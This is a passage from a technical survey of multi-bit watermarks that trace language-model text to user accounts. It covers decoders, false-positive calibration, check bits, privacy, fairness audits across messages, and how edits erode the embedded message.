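The provider can fix this by scrambling the number before embedding it. It uses a secret key to map each 24-bit string to a unique 24-bit string, as a cipher does, and the decoder reverses the mapping. Steganography starts the same way. In the procedure that *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* describes, the sender first encrypts the message so that the result is uniformly random, even if some messages are more common than others. We estimate that after scrambling, each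 value of each symbol would belong to 25% of the 10 million accounts, give or take about 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 accounts, the typical deviation would be about 1.4 points.

The scrambling has to mix the whole user number. BiMark's XOR and QuantileMark's relabelling balance the values on average over keys, but under a fixed key they only rename the values. If no account has a 3 as its first symbol, some other value will be missing from that position after renaming. A proper cipher removes these gaps by making every symbol depend on all the digits of the user number.

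If the provider also uses an error-correcting code, it should scramble the number first and then add the code, so that the decoder can correct errors before it reverses the scrambling. In the opposite order, reversing the scrambling would turn one wrong bit into many before the code could correct it. If an error remains after correction, the decoder will recover an unrelated number, which in our example belongs to a real account about 60% of the time.

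Scrambling makes the values equally common among accounts but not among texts. If one business customer generates 30% of all texts, its scrambled number is still the message in 30% of them. The messages would even out only if they included something that changes with each text, such as a timestamp scrambled together with the user number.

### A correct average with unequal recovery

Even with uniformly random symbols, message-unbiasedness doesn't make all messages equally easy to read. Suppose tokens a and b are equally likely at a step, and the symbol has three possible values. The first always gives a, the second always gives b, and the third gives either with equal probability. The average probability of a is (100% + 0% + 50%) / 3 = 50%, so the watermark is message-unbiased. Three equal bins would produce this arrangement.

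If n such steps carry the symbol and the key never relabels the values, the decoder's best guess is the first value when every token is a, the second when every token is b, and the third when both appear. It always recovers the first two values. It misreads the third whenever all n tokens match, so it recovers that value with probability 1 − 2^(1−n), which is 0% after one step, 75% after three and about 94% after five. The values also affect the text differently, since the first two fix the token at every step and the third leaves the model's choice unchanged.

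The four-token example is worse, because without relabelling no decoder could tell the symbols of the first three bins apart, however many such steps the text contained. Lemma 1 still holds, because it involves only sums of token probabilities, not how much the symbols' distributions differ.

Random relabelling distributes the weak bins among the symbol values, but again only on average over keys. Zhu and colleagues prove message-unbiasedness for the generated text, but about detection they say only that equal bins promote uniform evidence across messages.

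## Decoding the message and deciding whether one is there

Equal bins help only if the decoder makes good use of the evidence they create. The provider must also decide whether that evidence is strong enough to show that the text is watermarked.

### From votes to sampler scores

MPAC's decoder uses the least information because it only counts votes. Methods that transform the sampler's random numbers score tokens on a finer scale. With Gumbel-max sampling, a token's score is −ln(1 − r), where r is its random number after applying the candidate symbol's transformation.

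Fernandez and colleagues found that in text unrelated to the key, the total score over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with a mean of T and a standard deviation of √T. They also found that in watermarked text, the total for the right message is on average at least T + 0.645 × H, where H is the entropy of the whole text, calculated with natural logarithms. If all 300 tokens of a text carry the same message and the entropy is 1 bit per token, we calculate an average total of at least 434, which is 7.7 standard deviations above the 300 expected by chance.

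For tournament sampling, Jiang and colleagues use either a weighted mean of the keyed numbers or a Bayesian score.

A decoder that also has access to the model's probabilities can do better. For Gumbel-max sampling, Fernandez and colleagues show that the best score multiplies ln r by 1/p − 1, where p is the token's probability. A token with 80% probability then has a weight of 0.25, and one with 5% has a weight of 19. This score gave very strong evidence on intact text, but any edit reduced that evidence to the level of the ordinary score or below. The model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so an edit affects the weights of the tokens after it.

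### QuantileMark's log odds

QuantileMark depends on the model's probabilities from the start. Zhu and colleagues convert the probability P that a token came from a given bin into log posterior odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). They keep P between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so the score stays between −13.8 and 13.8.

For our example with candidates at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, we calculate the following scores.

| Token in the text | Each of the first three bins | Last bin |
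|---|---|---|
| 80% token | −0.79 | −2.71 |
| Any other candidate | −13.8 | 13.8 |

At each message position, the decoder picks the symbol value with the highest total score. It then averages the scores of the chosen values over the whole text and reports a watermark if this average exceeds a threshold.

A more conventional score is the log-likelihood ratio, ln(M × P), which compares the token's probability in the bin with its probability without a watermark. With four bins, it can't exceed ln 4 = 1.39, so even a token that identifies its bin with certainty adds little. Zhu and colleagues found that the two scores recovered about the same share of bits, but log odds detected the watermark better, with an AUC of 0.9989 on news articles compared with 0.9751 for the likelihood ratio.

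The log-likelihood ratios also show that the detector rebuilds the line imperfectly. If its probabilities were exact, the average ratio for watermarked text could not be negative, because tokens drawn from a bin are on average more likely in that bin than without a watermark. Zhu and colleagues measured averages of about −0.9 on both of their tasks, probably because their detector runs without the prompt. A provider could include the prompt only if it had stored it.

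### The cost of running the model again

QuantileMark's detector takes about a third of a second per text, so one machine could check about 250,000 texts a day. Zhu and colleagues argue that any provider able to generate the text can also check it, since checking never takes more computation than generating. But their models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger model would need more computation.

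Text-only detection isn't always faster. StealthInk, which doesn't run the model, took 0.65 seconds on news and 1.01 on answers in Zhu and colleagues' main test. Gloaguen and colleagues' version of StealthInk took only 0.011 seconds, while their version of MPAC took 0.49. The quality of the code can therefore matter more than whether the detector runs the model.

### When the detector assumes the wrong settings

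To rebuild the line, the detector also needs the temperature and the truncation, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. Zhu and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 1 with k = 128, then gave the detector other values. Bit accuracy stayed high when the detector assumed temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2, and even when it kept only the 8 most likely tokens. They explain that moderate changes usually preserve the order of the likely tokens, so each token's stretch of the line shifts only gradually.

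Our example mostly supports this, but it also shows how a small shift can cause a large error. If the detector assumes a temperature of 0.8, it calculates a probability of 88% for the 80% token. That token still covers the first three bins, and the other tokens still point to the last one.

If the detector assumes 1.2, it calculates a probability of only 73% for the token, so the token's stretch ends just before the last bin begins at 0.75. The detector therefore rules out the last bin and gives it a score of −13.8, even though that bin actually produces this token 20% of the time. Such errors occur only where a token's stretch ends close to the edge of a bin, which may be why they did little harm in the test.

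A provider that lets customers choose the temperature can't always know which value to assume when decoding. It could try several, but each one it tries is another chance to mistake unwatermarked text for watermarked text.

### Why ordinary text seems to contain a message

The decoder outputs a message even for human-written text, because at each message position some list always contains the most tokens from the text or ties for the most. Since the decoder picks the message that best fits the text, the message it outputs for human-written text usually fits better than one chosen at random.

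Suppose MPAC's decoder reads a human-written text of 300 tokens with 12 message positions and four lists. A list chosen in advance at each position would contain a quarter of the tokens, or 75 in total, with a standard deviation of 7.5. But the decoder chooses the fullest list after seeing the tokens. With 25 tokens at a position, we calculate that the fullest of four lists contains about 8.8 on average instead of 6.25. Over 12 positions that makes about 106 matching tokens, so the usual formula gives

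z = (106 − 75) / 7.5 ≈ 4.1.

If the detector used the threshold of z = 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for a green list, it would report a watermark in more than half of human-written texts, instead of about 3 in 100,000.

The inflation grows with message length. For four lists, we calculate that the average z in unwatermarked text is about 1.19 × √H, where H is now the number of message positions.

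| Message length | Message positions | Average matching tokens out of 300 | Average z by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4 | 93 | 2.4 |
| 24 bits | 12 | 106 | 4.1 |
| 44 bits | 22 | 117 | 5.6 |

A longer text doesn't help, because the surplus of matching tokens and the standard deviation both grow with the square root of the text length.

The watermark may still be easy to detect if we compare the number of matching tokens with its distribution in human text. In our 24-bit example, human text has an expected 106 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If half of the steps in a watermarked text allow a free choice and δ = 2, about 144 tokens match the true message, nearly nine standard deviations above the human average.

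Yoo and colleagues treated the count as if the lists had been fixed in advance, but noticed that the scores of unwatermarked text rose with message length. They tried several other statistics, including one that models the fullest list directly, but detection was no better or slightly worse. They suspect that their approximation is inaccurate when each position has few tokens. Another reason may be that lowering all scores by about the same amount leaves the texts in the same order, which would correct the stated false positive rate without making watermarked and unwatermarked text easier to separate.

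### Simulating unwatermarked text

Gloaguen and colleagues checked the stated false-positive rates by running detectors on 1,000 human-written news texts of 200 tokens each. A p-value is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested. The p-values of MPAC and StealthInk were badly calibrated, so their detectors reported a watermark in more texts than they should have. MPAC had 16 one-bit positions and two lists in this test, and we calculate an average z of about 3.2 for that setup using the usual formula.

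They repaired the p-values by simulation, known as the Monte Carlo method. For MPAC it works roughly as follows:

1. The program counts how many tokens the text has at each message position.
2. It assigns each of these tokens to a random list.
3. It finds the fullest list at each position and adds up the counts, as the real decoder does.
4. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated totals that are at least as high as the real one.

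After the repair, the detectors flagged human texts as watermarked no more often than the stated rate. But the test used only 1,000 texts, so it provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 1,000. The simulation also needs several million runs to estimate a p-value of one in a million.

Methods that try every message need a correction for the number of attempts. Fernandez and colleagues apply one to cyclic shift, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the method's p-values were valid without modification. DISC's decoder also searches for where the watermark begins in the text, so Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues calculate a global p-value that covers every combination of message and starting point.

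### Testing the threshold on real text

The simulation assumes that tokens fall into the lists independently, which isn't true of repeated text. Fernandez and colleagues found an unwatermarked text with so many repeated line breaks that its p-value for a green list was 10^−21. In their larger check on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys each, the usual z-test produced far more false positives than it should have. Using exact distributions reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

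The remaining fix was to count each combination of context and token only once. The measured rates then matched the theory almost perfectly, except when the seed used the key alone. Skipping every repeated context would also work, but it discards more tokens and so misses more watermarks.

A provider should still test the threshold on real text, because a threshold that works on news may fail on recipes or legal contracts. He et al. want the false positive limit to hold for every possible source of text because ordinary text varies so much.

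The test also needs many unwatermarked texts. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, calculates that a detector must process 3,688 independent unwatermarked items without a false positive to show, at 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 1 in a million requires about 3.7 million items. Zhu and colleagues used 500 unwatermarked texts per task, so their threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the five highest-scoring texts.

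The choice of unwatermarked text matters especially for QuantileMark. At a 1% false positive rate, its detector caught every watermarked answer when the comparison text was human answers, but 95.0% when it was unwatermarked answers from the same model. The threshold must therefore have been higher in the second case, and with a threshold set on human answers, the detector would flag more than 1% of unwatermarked model answers. Watermarked text differs from human text partly because a model wrote it. If a provider watermarks only some of its products, it should include unwatermarked output from the others in the test.

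### Confidence in single bits

Some bits may be clear even when the message as a whole is unreadable. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore measure bit accuracy at a 1% false positive rate, which counts a bit only if it is correct and its p-value is below 0.01.

We calculate that with binomial encoding, a bit needs at least 173 of the 300 votes in a 300-token text to meet this standard. With position allocation and 32 one-bit positions, each bit gets only about nine votes, and all nine must agree. A position with seven tokens or fewer can't meet the standard, because seven random votes all agree about 1.6% of the time.

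This helps explain why binomial encoding does so well on this measure. For Chinese questions with 32-bit messages, it recovered 89.1% of the bits with confidence, compared with 35.8% for the best earlier method.

Bit accuracy and detection rates can't replace the measure. Gloaguen and colleagues give an example of two watermarks that both have 80% bit accuracy and a 50% detection rate. With the first, the decoder reads the bit confidently and correctly in 50% of texts and is never confidently wrong. With the second, it is confidently right in 40% of texts and confidently wrong in 10%. This difference matters to a provider deciding whether to accuse someone.

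The 1% false positive rate applies to each bit separately. If 32 bits are independent, we calculate that 28% of unwatermarked texts contain at least one bit that seems significant. To test whether a text as a whole is watermarked, Gloaguen and colleagues measure how far the votes for each bit differ from an even split, add up the results for all bits, and compare the total with totals from simulated votes.

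### Why helping weak bits lowers confidence

A small example of our own illustrates the stateful encoder's trade-off between recovering whole messages and being confident in individual bits. Suppose a message has two bits and the text has 300 tokens.

| Encoder | Correct votes, first bit | Correct votes, second bit | Whole message correct? | Bits recovered with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 190 | 149 | No | 1 |
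| Stateful | 168 | 168 | Yes | 0 |

The stateful encoder moves votes from the first bit to the second. Both are now decoded correctly, but neither reaches 173 votes. Gloaguen and colleagues found that this encoder also makes the watermark harder to detect, since no bit stands out clearly from random noise.

The better encoder therefore depends on what the provider does with the result. The basic encoder suits a provider that searches large amounts of text for any sign of a watermark, or that can use part of a message. The stateful encoder is better if only the full user number is useful, but the provider then needs another way to tell a real message from a random one.

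### Check bits

Error-detection codes provide another way to check a decoded message. The encoder computes k check bits from the message and embeds them with it, and the decoder accepts a message only if its check bits match. Gloaguen and colleagues mention the most common kind, the cyclic redundancy check, which lets through about one in 2^k wrong messages, or one in 256 with 8 check bits and one in 65,536 with 16.

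That figure applies to random messages. A well-chosen cyclic redundancy check catches every error confined to k neighbouring bits, so it always catches a single misread two-bit symbol whose bits are adjacent.

Unwatermarked material may pass a check more often than random messages would, because the messages that decoders find in it aren't always random. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that WavMark, an audio watermark, decoded mostly zeros from genuine recordings, so its theoretical false positive rate was wrong in practice. A text decoder that breaks ties in favour of 0 could have the same problem. The simplest cyclic redundancy check accepts a message of all zeros, because its check bits are also all zeros. Starting the calculation from a nonzero value prevents this.

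Check bits also give less protection when a provider tests several candidate messages. Yoo and colleagues suggest listing up to 16 likely candidates when some symbols are doubtful. If the provider tests all 16 and accepts any with valid check bits, the chance of accepting a random message rises from one in 65,536 to about one in 4,096 with 16 check bits.

### How many users the provider would wrongly name

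Suppose a provider with 10 million accounts scans 10 million texts of 300 tokens each. Its watermarked model generated 100,000 of them, and humans wrote the rest. If its detector catches 95% of the watermarked texts and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it flags 95,000 watermarked texts and 9,900 human ones as watermarked.

User numbers have 24 bits, and about 60% of the possible numbers belong to real accounts. For message accuracy, we use our earlier estimates for QuantileMark, which are 39% at 24 bits, 13% at 32 bits and 4% at 40 bits. These estimates assume that symbol errors are independent. We also assume that k check bits let through exactly a fraction 2^−k of wrong messages.

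| Check bits | Total message length | Texts traced to the right account | Texts traced to a wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 bits | 37,000 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 32 bits | 12,000 | 215 |
| 16 | 40 bits | 3,800 | 1 |

Without check bits, more than half of the accounts the provider names are wrong. About 85% of these mistakes occur because the decoder misreads the message in a watermarked text, so a stricter test for whether a watermark is present would not remove most of them. Check bits remove them, but they also lengthen the message, which makes the right account harder to recover.

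The result also depends on how common watermarked text is. If only 1,000 of the 10 million texts came from the model, 8 check bits would leave about 124 correct account names and 25 wrong ones. The share of wrong names would rise from under 2% to 17% with the same watermark and detector.

The risk is much lower if other evidence already points to one account and the provider only checks whether the text carries that account's number. Unwatermarked text that decodes to a random 24-bit number matches a particular account about once in 17 million cases. Allowing one wrong bit raises the chance to about one in 670,000, because 25 numbers then count as a match. The provider also has to choose the suspect before decoding the text.

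### What a decoded user number proves

If the tests are sound, a decoded number is good evidence that the text, or a large part of it, came from the model through a certain account. It doesn't show who used the account, which colleagues may share or a thief may have taken over. It also doesn't show who published the text. A customer might send a harmless draft to someone who adds a false accusation and posts it, and the decoded number would still be the customer's.

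Someone could also imitate the watermark. Jiang and colleagues describe attackers who lack the key but can prompt the model. These attackers compare the model's word sequences with ordinary text to estimate which words the watermark favours, then use another model to write text that the detector accepts. Methods that consistently favour certain tokens are the most vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues argue that a multi-bit watermark is harder to imitate, because different tokens carry different symbols, and that one which preserves the model's distribution is harder still. Check bits offer little protection against imitation, because they are meant to guard against accidents and anyone who knows the rule can compute them.

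The absence of a watermark proves even less, because the text may come from another model or an editor may have removed the signal. Gloaguen and colleagues warn against treating a detector's result as stronger evidence of authorship than the statistics support, and against relying on a watermark as the only protection from abuse.

### Privacy

Yoo and colleagues argue that watermarking protects privacy better than logging every query, because the provider learns something only if the user publishes the text. They add that people often publish where others can identify them anyway, such as on social media. Zhu and colleagues likewise call the watermark harmless as long as the text stays private.

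These arguments don't help people who publish anonymously. An employee who uses a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint could reveal their identity to the provider, and to anyone who can force the provider to cooperate. If two anonymous accounts post texts with the same user number, an outsider with access to the decoder can infer that the accounts probably belong to the same person, even without the customer database.

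Gloaguen and colleagues also object to the imbalance of power, since users may be unable to see what the provider embeds or who can read it. They recommend that providers disclose the watermark, embed only what a specific purpose requires, control access to the keys, and set stricter thresholds for decisions with more serious consequences. A provider that only wants to know which model version wrote a text, for example, can leave out the user number.

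## Checking that every message is recovered equally well

A provider that traces texts to accounts needs to know whether some accounts are harder to trace than others. Let β(m) be the probability that the decoder fails to output message m from a text that carries it. Recovery is fair if β(m) is the same for every message. We can't tell whether recovery is fair from the average of β(m) over all messages, so we also need the worst-message error, the largest β(m).

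Fernandez and colleagues distinguish between failing to detect a watermark and detecting it but naming the wrong user, which they call a false accusation. Two messages can have the same β(m) even if one mostly leads to misses and the other to false accusations, so a provider should count the two kinds of failure separately.

### How an average can hide one bad message

Xu and colleagues tested MajorMark with 20 users, each with a random 32-bit message and 500 tokens of text. With RSBH and a bias of δ = 6, the average bit accuracy was 97.5%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points between users. We can work out from these two numbers that the decoder read 19 messages perfectly and got half the bits wrong in the other. With δ = 4, it again read 19 perfectly and got 15 of the 32 bits wrong in the other.

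A single user had all the errors here, but the average could also be 97.5% if most users had one wrong bit. We can't tell whether the message caused the errors, because each user also had different prompts and a single failure could be due to chance.

When there are many possible messages, a few that are recovered poorly barely change average message accuracy. If 1,000 of the 16.8 million possible 24-bit messages could never be read, the average would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points.

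Huang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-message error. They prove that no message in their optimal watermark has an error above a certain bound, and He and colleagues prove that the average error can't be below that bound, so every message has the same error.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model chooses among three tokens and the watermark carries one of two messages. We calculate from their table that the decoder recovers each message 85% of the time, misses it 5% of the time and outputs the other message 10% of the time. The example allows a false positive rate of 90%, far too high for real use. Practical watermarks don't come with a guarantee that every message is recovered equally well, so we need another reason to expect it.

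### Linear codes and symmetric channels

A classical result in coding theory gives sufficient conditions for every codeword to have the same probability of error. The channel flips each bit independently with the same probability, below 50%, whether the bit is 0 or 1. The code is linear, which means that the XOR of any two codewords is also a codeword. The decoder picks the codeword that differs from the received string in the fewest places, which is the maximum-likelihood choice, and breaks ties at random.

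The received string is c ⊕ e, where c is the codeword sent and e has a 1 wherever the channel flipped a bit. XORing the received string and every codeword with c turns the received string into e and the sent codeword into all zeros. The set of codewords stays the same because the code is linear. No distances change, so the decoder makes an error for c with exactly the same flips as for the all-zero codeword. The flips don't depend on c, so the error probabilities are equal too.

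The result also covers messages sent without an error-correcting code, since the set of all bit strings is a linear code. It holds even if some bits are noisier than others, as long as the decoder weights them accordingly.

Text breaks several of these conditions. The noise depends on the message. At our step with candidates at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, MPAC's decoder gets a correct vote 97% of the time for one symbol value but only 28% of the time for another. Errors at different steps aren't independent, because each token affects the contexts and probabilities that follow. The message can also change the length of the answer. A decoder that counts votes equally is usually not a maximum-likelihood decoder.

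Random numbers from the key can restore some of the symmetry. WeaveMark, from Park and colleagues, encodes 12-bit messages with the extended Golay code and 16-bit messages with a Reed–Muller code, both standard linear codes. Like BiMark, it also XORs each bit with a random bit derived from the key, so 0s and 1s are subject to the same noise on average over keys.

ArcMark, from Gilani and colleagues, combines a random linear code with a random rotation of the circle. Its code uses sums modulo p instead of XOR, but a similar argument works. For any message, we can replace the random numbers that belong to its 1 bits with their negatives, which are equally likely. The competing messages then differ from it in the same way as they would from the all-zero message. By our reasoning, all messages therefore have the same average error over keys, as long as the number of possible rotations is a multiple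 of p.

### Why random relabelling treats all messages alike

A more general argument covers watermarks that split the message into symbols, and it doesn't require independent errors. At each step, a symbol value selects one of M slots, such as a bin in QuantileMark or a vocabulary list in MPAC. For each context, the key chooses a message position and a random one-to-one assignment of symbol values to slots, with all assignments equally likely. We can then prove that any two messages, a and b, have the same error on average over keys:

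1. Take any key K. Construct a partner key K′ that makes the same choices, with one change. Wherever a and b have different values at a message position, K′ swaps the slots of those two values at every context assigned to that position.
2. Embedding b with K′ now uses the same slot at every step as embedding a with K. If the random draws within the slots are also the same, the two texts are identical.
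3. The decoder's scores under K′ are the same as under K, except that the two swapped values have exchanged scores. It therefore recovers b under K′ exactly when it recovers a under K, provided that it breaks ties at random.
4. K′ is as likely as K, and each key has exactly one partner. Averaging over all keys therefore gives the same error for a and b.

Repeated contexts don't affect the proof, because K′ makes the same swap each time. The proof also applies to text quality, since the two messages produce the same texts equally often. A random rotation of the slots would work in place of a full shuffle.

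The proof does not require the slots to have equal probability, so it also covers MPAC. Zhu and colleagues object that vocabulary lists favour some messages. This is true at a single step, but on average over keys MPAC gives no user number an advantage. MPAC reduces text quality by the same average amount for every user.

Equal recovery is therefore a separate property from message-unbiasedness, which MPAC lacks. A watermark can treat all messages equally badly.

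The proof does not cover watermarks in which the choice of message changes more than the labels. WaterMod always assigns the most likely token to value 0, so there is no random assignment to swap. StealthInk with two-bit symbols shuffles the vocabulary, but its rule treats the lists at the ends of the probability line differently from those in the middle.

In MajorMark, swapping two pieces of the vocabulary can turn the message 1100 into 1010, but not into 1110, because 1110 favours three pieces instead of two. The proof therefore covers only messages with the same number of majority bits. Xu and colleagues' formula implies that a random 32-bit message favours about 57% of the vocabulary on average. A message with 23 majority bits favours 72%, and one with 26 favours 81%, which leaves fewer tokens to contrast with the favoured ones. This explains why the decoder recovered messages with 26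 majority bits less accurately than those with 23 at δ = 2.

### One key for all users

The proof would still hold if the provider used the key to draw a single assignment and applied it at every step. Each value would be equally likely to get the best slot, but the value that got it would keep it for as long as the provider used that key. Drawing a new assignment for each context reduces these lasting differences but doesn't remove them when many texts share the same contexts.

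Suppose a standard letter has ten words that vary, but the few tokens before each one are always the same. All ten steps carry the same two-bit symbol, and each offers our four candidates. At each step, QuantileMark's key assigns the last bin, the only one that can produce a less likely token, to one of the four values. The most common split gives the four values the last bin at 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the ten steps, and it occurs with about 29% of keys. We calculated what happens to each value under such a key.

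| Steps at which the value has the last bin | Symbol error rate | Average surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.44 bits |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.16 bits |
| 2 | 4% | 0.88 bits |
| 1 | 0% | 0.60 bits |

A less likely token at any of these steps identifies the value. If a value has the last bin k times, the chance that no such token appears is 0.2^k. In that case, the letter contains only 80% tokens, and the decoder attributes it to the value that has the last bin least often. That value is therefore always recovered, and its users get the least surprising text.

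A different key would give these advantages to other values, so no value has an advantage on average over keys. But users with the value in the third row would have a 4% error rate at this message position in every such letter until the provider changed the key.

The differences are much smaller in varied text. If a user's texts contain 10,000 different contexts that carry a given symbol, the symbol's value will typically have the last bin at 25% of steps, give or take about half a percentage point.

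Proposition 1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the probability that a text uses the bins unevenly. The bound is small for 300 different contexts, but those contexts are spread across all message positions. For a single symbol with 25 tokens, the bound on the probability of a 10-point deviation is 121%, so it guarantees nothing. We calculate that the actual probability is about 25%.

Zhu and colleagues' proposition also treats the sequence of contexts as given and assumes that the bins are independent of it. This is an idealisation, because the tokens in watermarked text depend on the bins, which is what allows the decoder to read the message. If all contexts are different, the same bound still follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, because each new bin is random given everything before it. The proposition limits only how unevenly a message uses the bins and does not directly limit decoding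 errors.

### Ties and weak bits

Even with perfect relabelling, a decoder that always resolves ties in favour of the lowest value can still recover some messages better than others. Suppose a message has 24 one-bit positions with ten votes each. Half of the votes come from steps with no choice of token, and the others are correct 88% of the time, as with δ = 2 and equal vocabulary lists. We calculate that 11% of positions end in a tie.

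| Message | Message accuracy if ties become 0 | Message accuracy if ties are random |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 26% | 6% |
| Half zeros, half ones | 6% | 6% |
| All ones | 1% | 6% |

The average over all messages would hardly reveal the problem, because most messages contain similar numbers of zeros and ones. The votes for a one-bit position can't tie when their number is odd, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

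Decoders with finer scores can also produce ties. In QuantileMark, the 80% token in our example gives the same score to three of the four bins. If a message position has only one such token, three symbol values can tie for the highest score. Zhu and colleagues' decoding formula picks the value with the highest score but doesn't specify how to break ties.

Storing some bits less reliably than others needn't make any message harder to recover than another, since the same bit positions are weak in every message. But it affects who is wrongly blamed for a text when its message is decoded incorrectly. WeaveMark avoids this problem by shuffling its layers.

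Suppose a provider numbers 10 million accounts from 0 and the most significant of the 24 bits is weak. Misreading this bit changes the account number by 8,388,608. This produces another customer's number for about 3.2 million accounts and an unused number, which the provider can reject, for the other 6.8 million. Scrambling the account numbers before embedding them removes this pattern.

### What published tests reveal

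Published experiments mostly report averages. Zhu and colleagues did not break down QuantileMark's results by message. Park and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each bit of the message. This shows which bits are harder to recover, but not whether zeros are easier to recover than ones.

Xu and colleagues report how much accuracy varies between their 20 users' messages, which is closer to what we need. For 32-bit messages at δ = 2, we compared this variation with what chance would produce if every message had the same true accuracy. For MPAC, we assumed symbol errors are independent and all wrong values are equally likely. For the other methods, we assumed independent bit errors.

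| Method | Average bit accuracy | Measured standard deviation | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAC | 89.2% | 6.7 points | 6.4 points |
| MajorMark | 96.7% | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| MajorMark+ | 97.8% | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |

Chance can explain nearly all of the spread, so these data give no sign that some random messages are harder to recover than others. But one 500-token sample per message is too little to detect a moderate difference. Random messages are also rarely lopsided, and MajorMark handles lopsided messages differently.

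### How to audit a watermark

A provider can test for unfairness directly:

1. Fix one key, the one it plans to use, and keep the model and decoder settings the same throughout.
2. Choose prompts that represent real use, including forms and other repetitive text. Use the same prompts for every message, so that difficult prompts don't make a message look worse.
3. Choose many random messages and add structured ones, such as all zeros, all ones, a single repeated symbol value and the lowest account numbers. Feed these directly to the encoder, since scrambling would hide their structure.
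4. Generate the texts, run the full detector and record whether it recovers the message, misses the watermark or outputs a wrong message.
5. Count how often the decoder reads each symbol value as each other value, and arrange the results in a confusion table.
6. Compare text quality between messages, prompt by prompt.
7. Repeat the test with several other keys.

If the message includes check bits, the provider should count rejected messages separately, because no one is accused when a message is rejected. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that even with perfect message accuracy, the useful length is the total length minus the check bits. A fair comparison between watermarks should therefore use the same number of useful bits.

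The confusion table can show the cause of a problem as well as its size. We calculated the table below for MPAC with four lists, δ = 2 and three votes per message position. In this setup, half the steps offer no choice, and the decoder breaks ties by choosing the lowest value.

| True value | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 8% | 8% |
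| 2 | 28% | 17% | 47% | 8% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 8% | 47% |

The errors are concentrated in the columns for the lowest values. If the decoder broke ties at random, it would recover every value 56% of the time and misread it as each of the other values 15% of the time. Most message positions get more than three votes, so the skew toward low values would be weaker in a real table.

Testing several keys distinguishes design flaws from the chance effects of a single key. If the same value is recovered least reliably under every key, the provider should check for a biased tie rule or missing relabelling. If the least reliable value changes with the key, the likely cause is contexts that recur across texts. The provider could then stop embedding in its most common templates or change the key more often.

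### How many texts an audit needs

Suppose one symbol value has an error rate of 7.5%, our earlier estimate for QuantileMark on answers to questions, and another has 9.5%. We calculate that the provider needs about 3,050 decodings of each value to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Comparing all four values means testing six pairs, and a simple correction for this raises the requirement to about 4,700 decodings of each value.

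Each 24-bit message contains 12 symbols, so about 1,600 texts with random messages would be enough. Random messages also mix the four values within each text, so a difficult text affects all of them about equally. Messages that repeat a single value lack this advantage and need more texts.

If Zhu and colleagues used random messages, their 500 texts per task contain about 1,500 decodings of each value. A simple recount could then detect a difference of about three percentage points between the recovery rates of two values.

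Comparing whole messages takes far more work. Distinguishing a message accuracy of 39% from one of 34% requires about 1,450 texts for each of the two messages, which is impossible for millions of accounts. The provider can instead sample 1,000 accounts, generate ten texts for each and check whether accuracy varies more between accounts than chance would explain. We estimate that this check would usually detect a standard deviation of five or six percentage points in the accounts' true message accuracy. It could still miss a few very bad messages, so the audit should also include the structured messages most likely to be recovered poorly.

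Differences in quality can be easier to detect. In Xu and colleagues' test of MPAC at δ = 2, the standard deviation of perplexity between users was 0.70. With a similar spread, about 190 samples per message would be enough to detect a perplexity difference of 0.2, and using the same prompts for both messages should reduce that number.

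## Keeping the message readable after edits

So far we have assumed that the decoder gets the text exactly as the model wrote it. But people often change a few words before they publish it, and someone who wants to remove the message may have another model rewrite the whole text.

### How one edit spoils several votes

An edit damages the message in two ways. A replaced token loses its vote, because the encoder didn't choose the new token. The new token also changes the context hash at the steps that follow, so the decoder draws the wrong random numbers there. With MPAC, the decoder then assigns each of those votes to a random message position and a random value.

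With a three-token context, a vote is spoiled if its own token or any of the three before it changes. If someone replaces each token independently with a probability of 10%, we calculate that about 34% of the votes are spoiled (1 − 0.9^4), compared with 19% for a one-token context. Edits do less damage when they are close together. With the three-token context, replacing 30 consecutive tokens out of 300 spoils 33 votes, or 11%.

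Spoiled votes are random, so some are correct by chance, but they still dilute the evidence. A text with 65.6% of its votes intact contains about as much evidence as an unedited text 43% as long (0.656²), so 300 edited tokens are equivalent to about 130 unedited ones.

This account fits measured results well. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted or replaced words in texts with 32-bit messages. BiMark's bit accuracy was 76.2% before the edits. We predicted its accuracy after the edits by assuming a three-token context, independent edits and normally distributed vote totals.

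| Words changed | Votes still intact | Predicted bit accuracy | Measured after deletion | Measured after synonym substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 66.4% | 66.6% |
| 20% | 41% | 61% | 60.3% | 61.6% |
| 30% | 24% | 57% | 56.4% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 6% | 52% | 52.0% | 53.6% |

The same calculation overestimates MirrorMark's bit accuracy after 10% of the words changed, predicting 63% when the actual figure was 54%. MirrorMark also counts tokens within frames, so an edit can leave its decoder misaligned for longer.

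Gloaguen and colleagues likewise attribute most of the loss to changed contexts. They suggest computing the seed from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens, so that replacing a word with a synonym would often leave the seed unchanged, but they did not test this.

Edits don't by themselves make some messages harder to recover than others. In our earlier proof about random relabelling, we paired up keys so that two messages produce identical texts. An editor who sees only the text would treat identical texts the same way, so the two messages still have the same error on average over keys.

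### Correcting wrong symbols with a Reed–Solomon code

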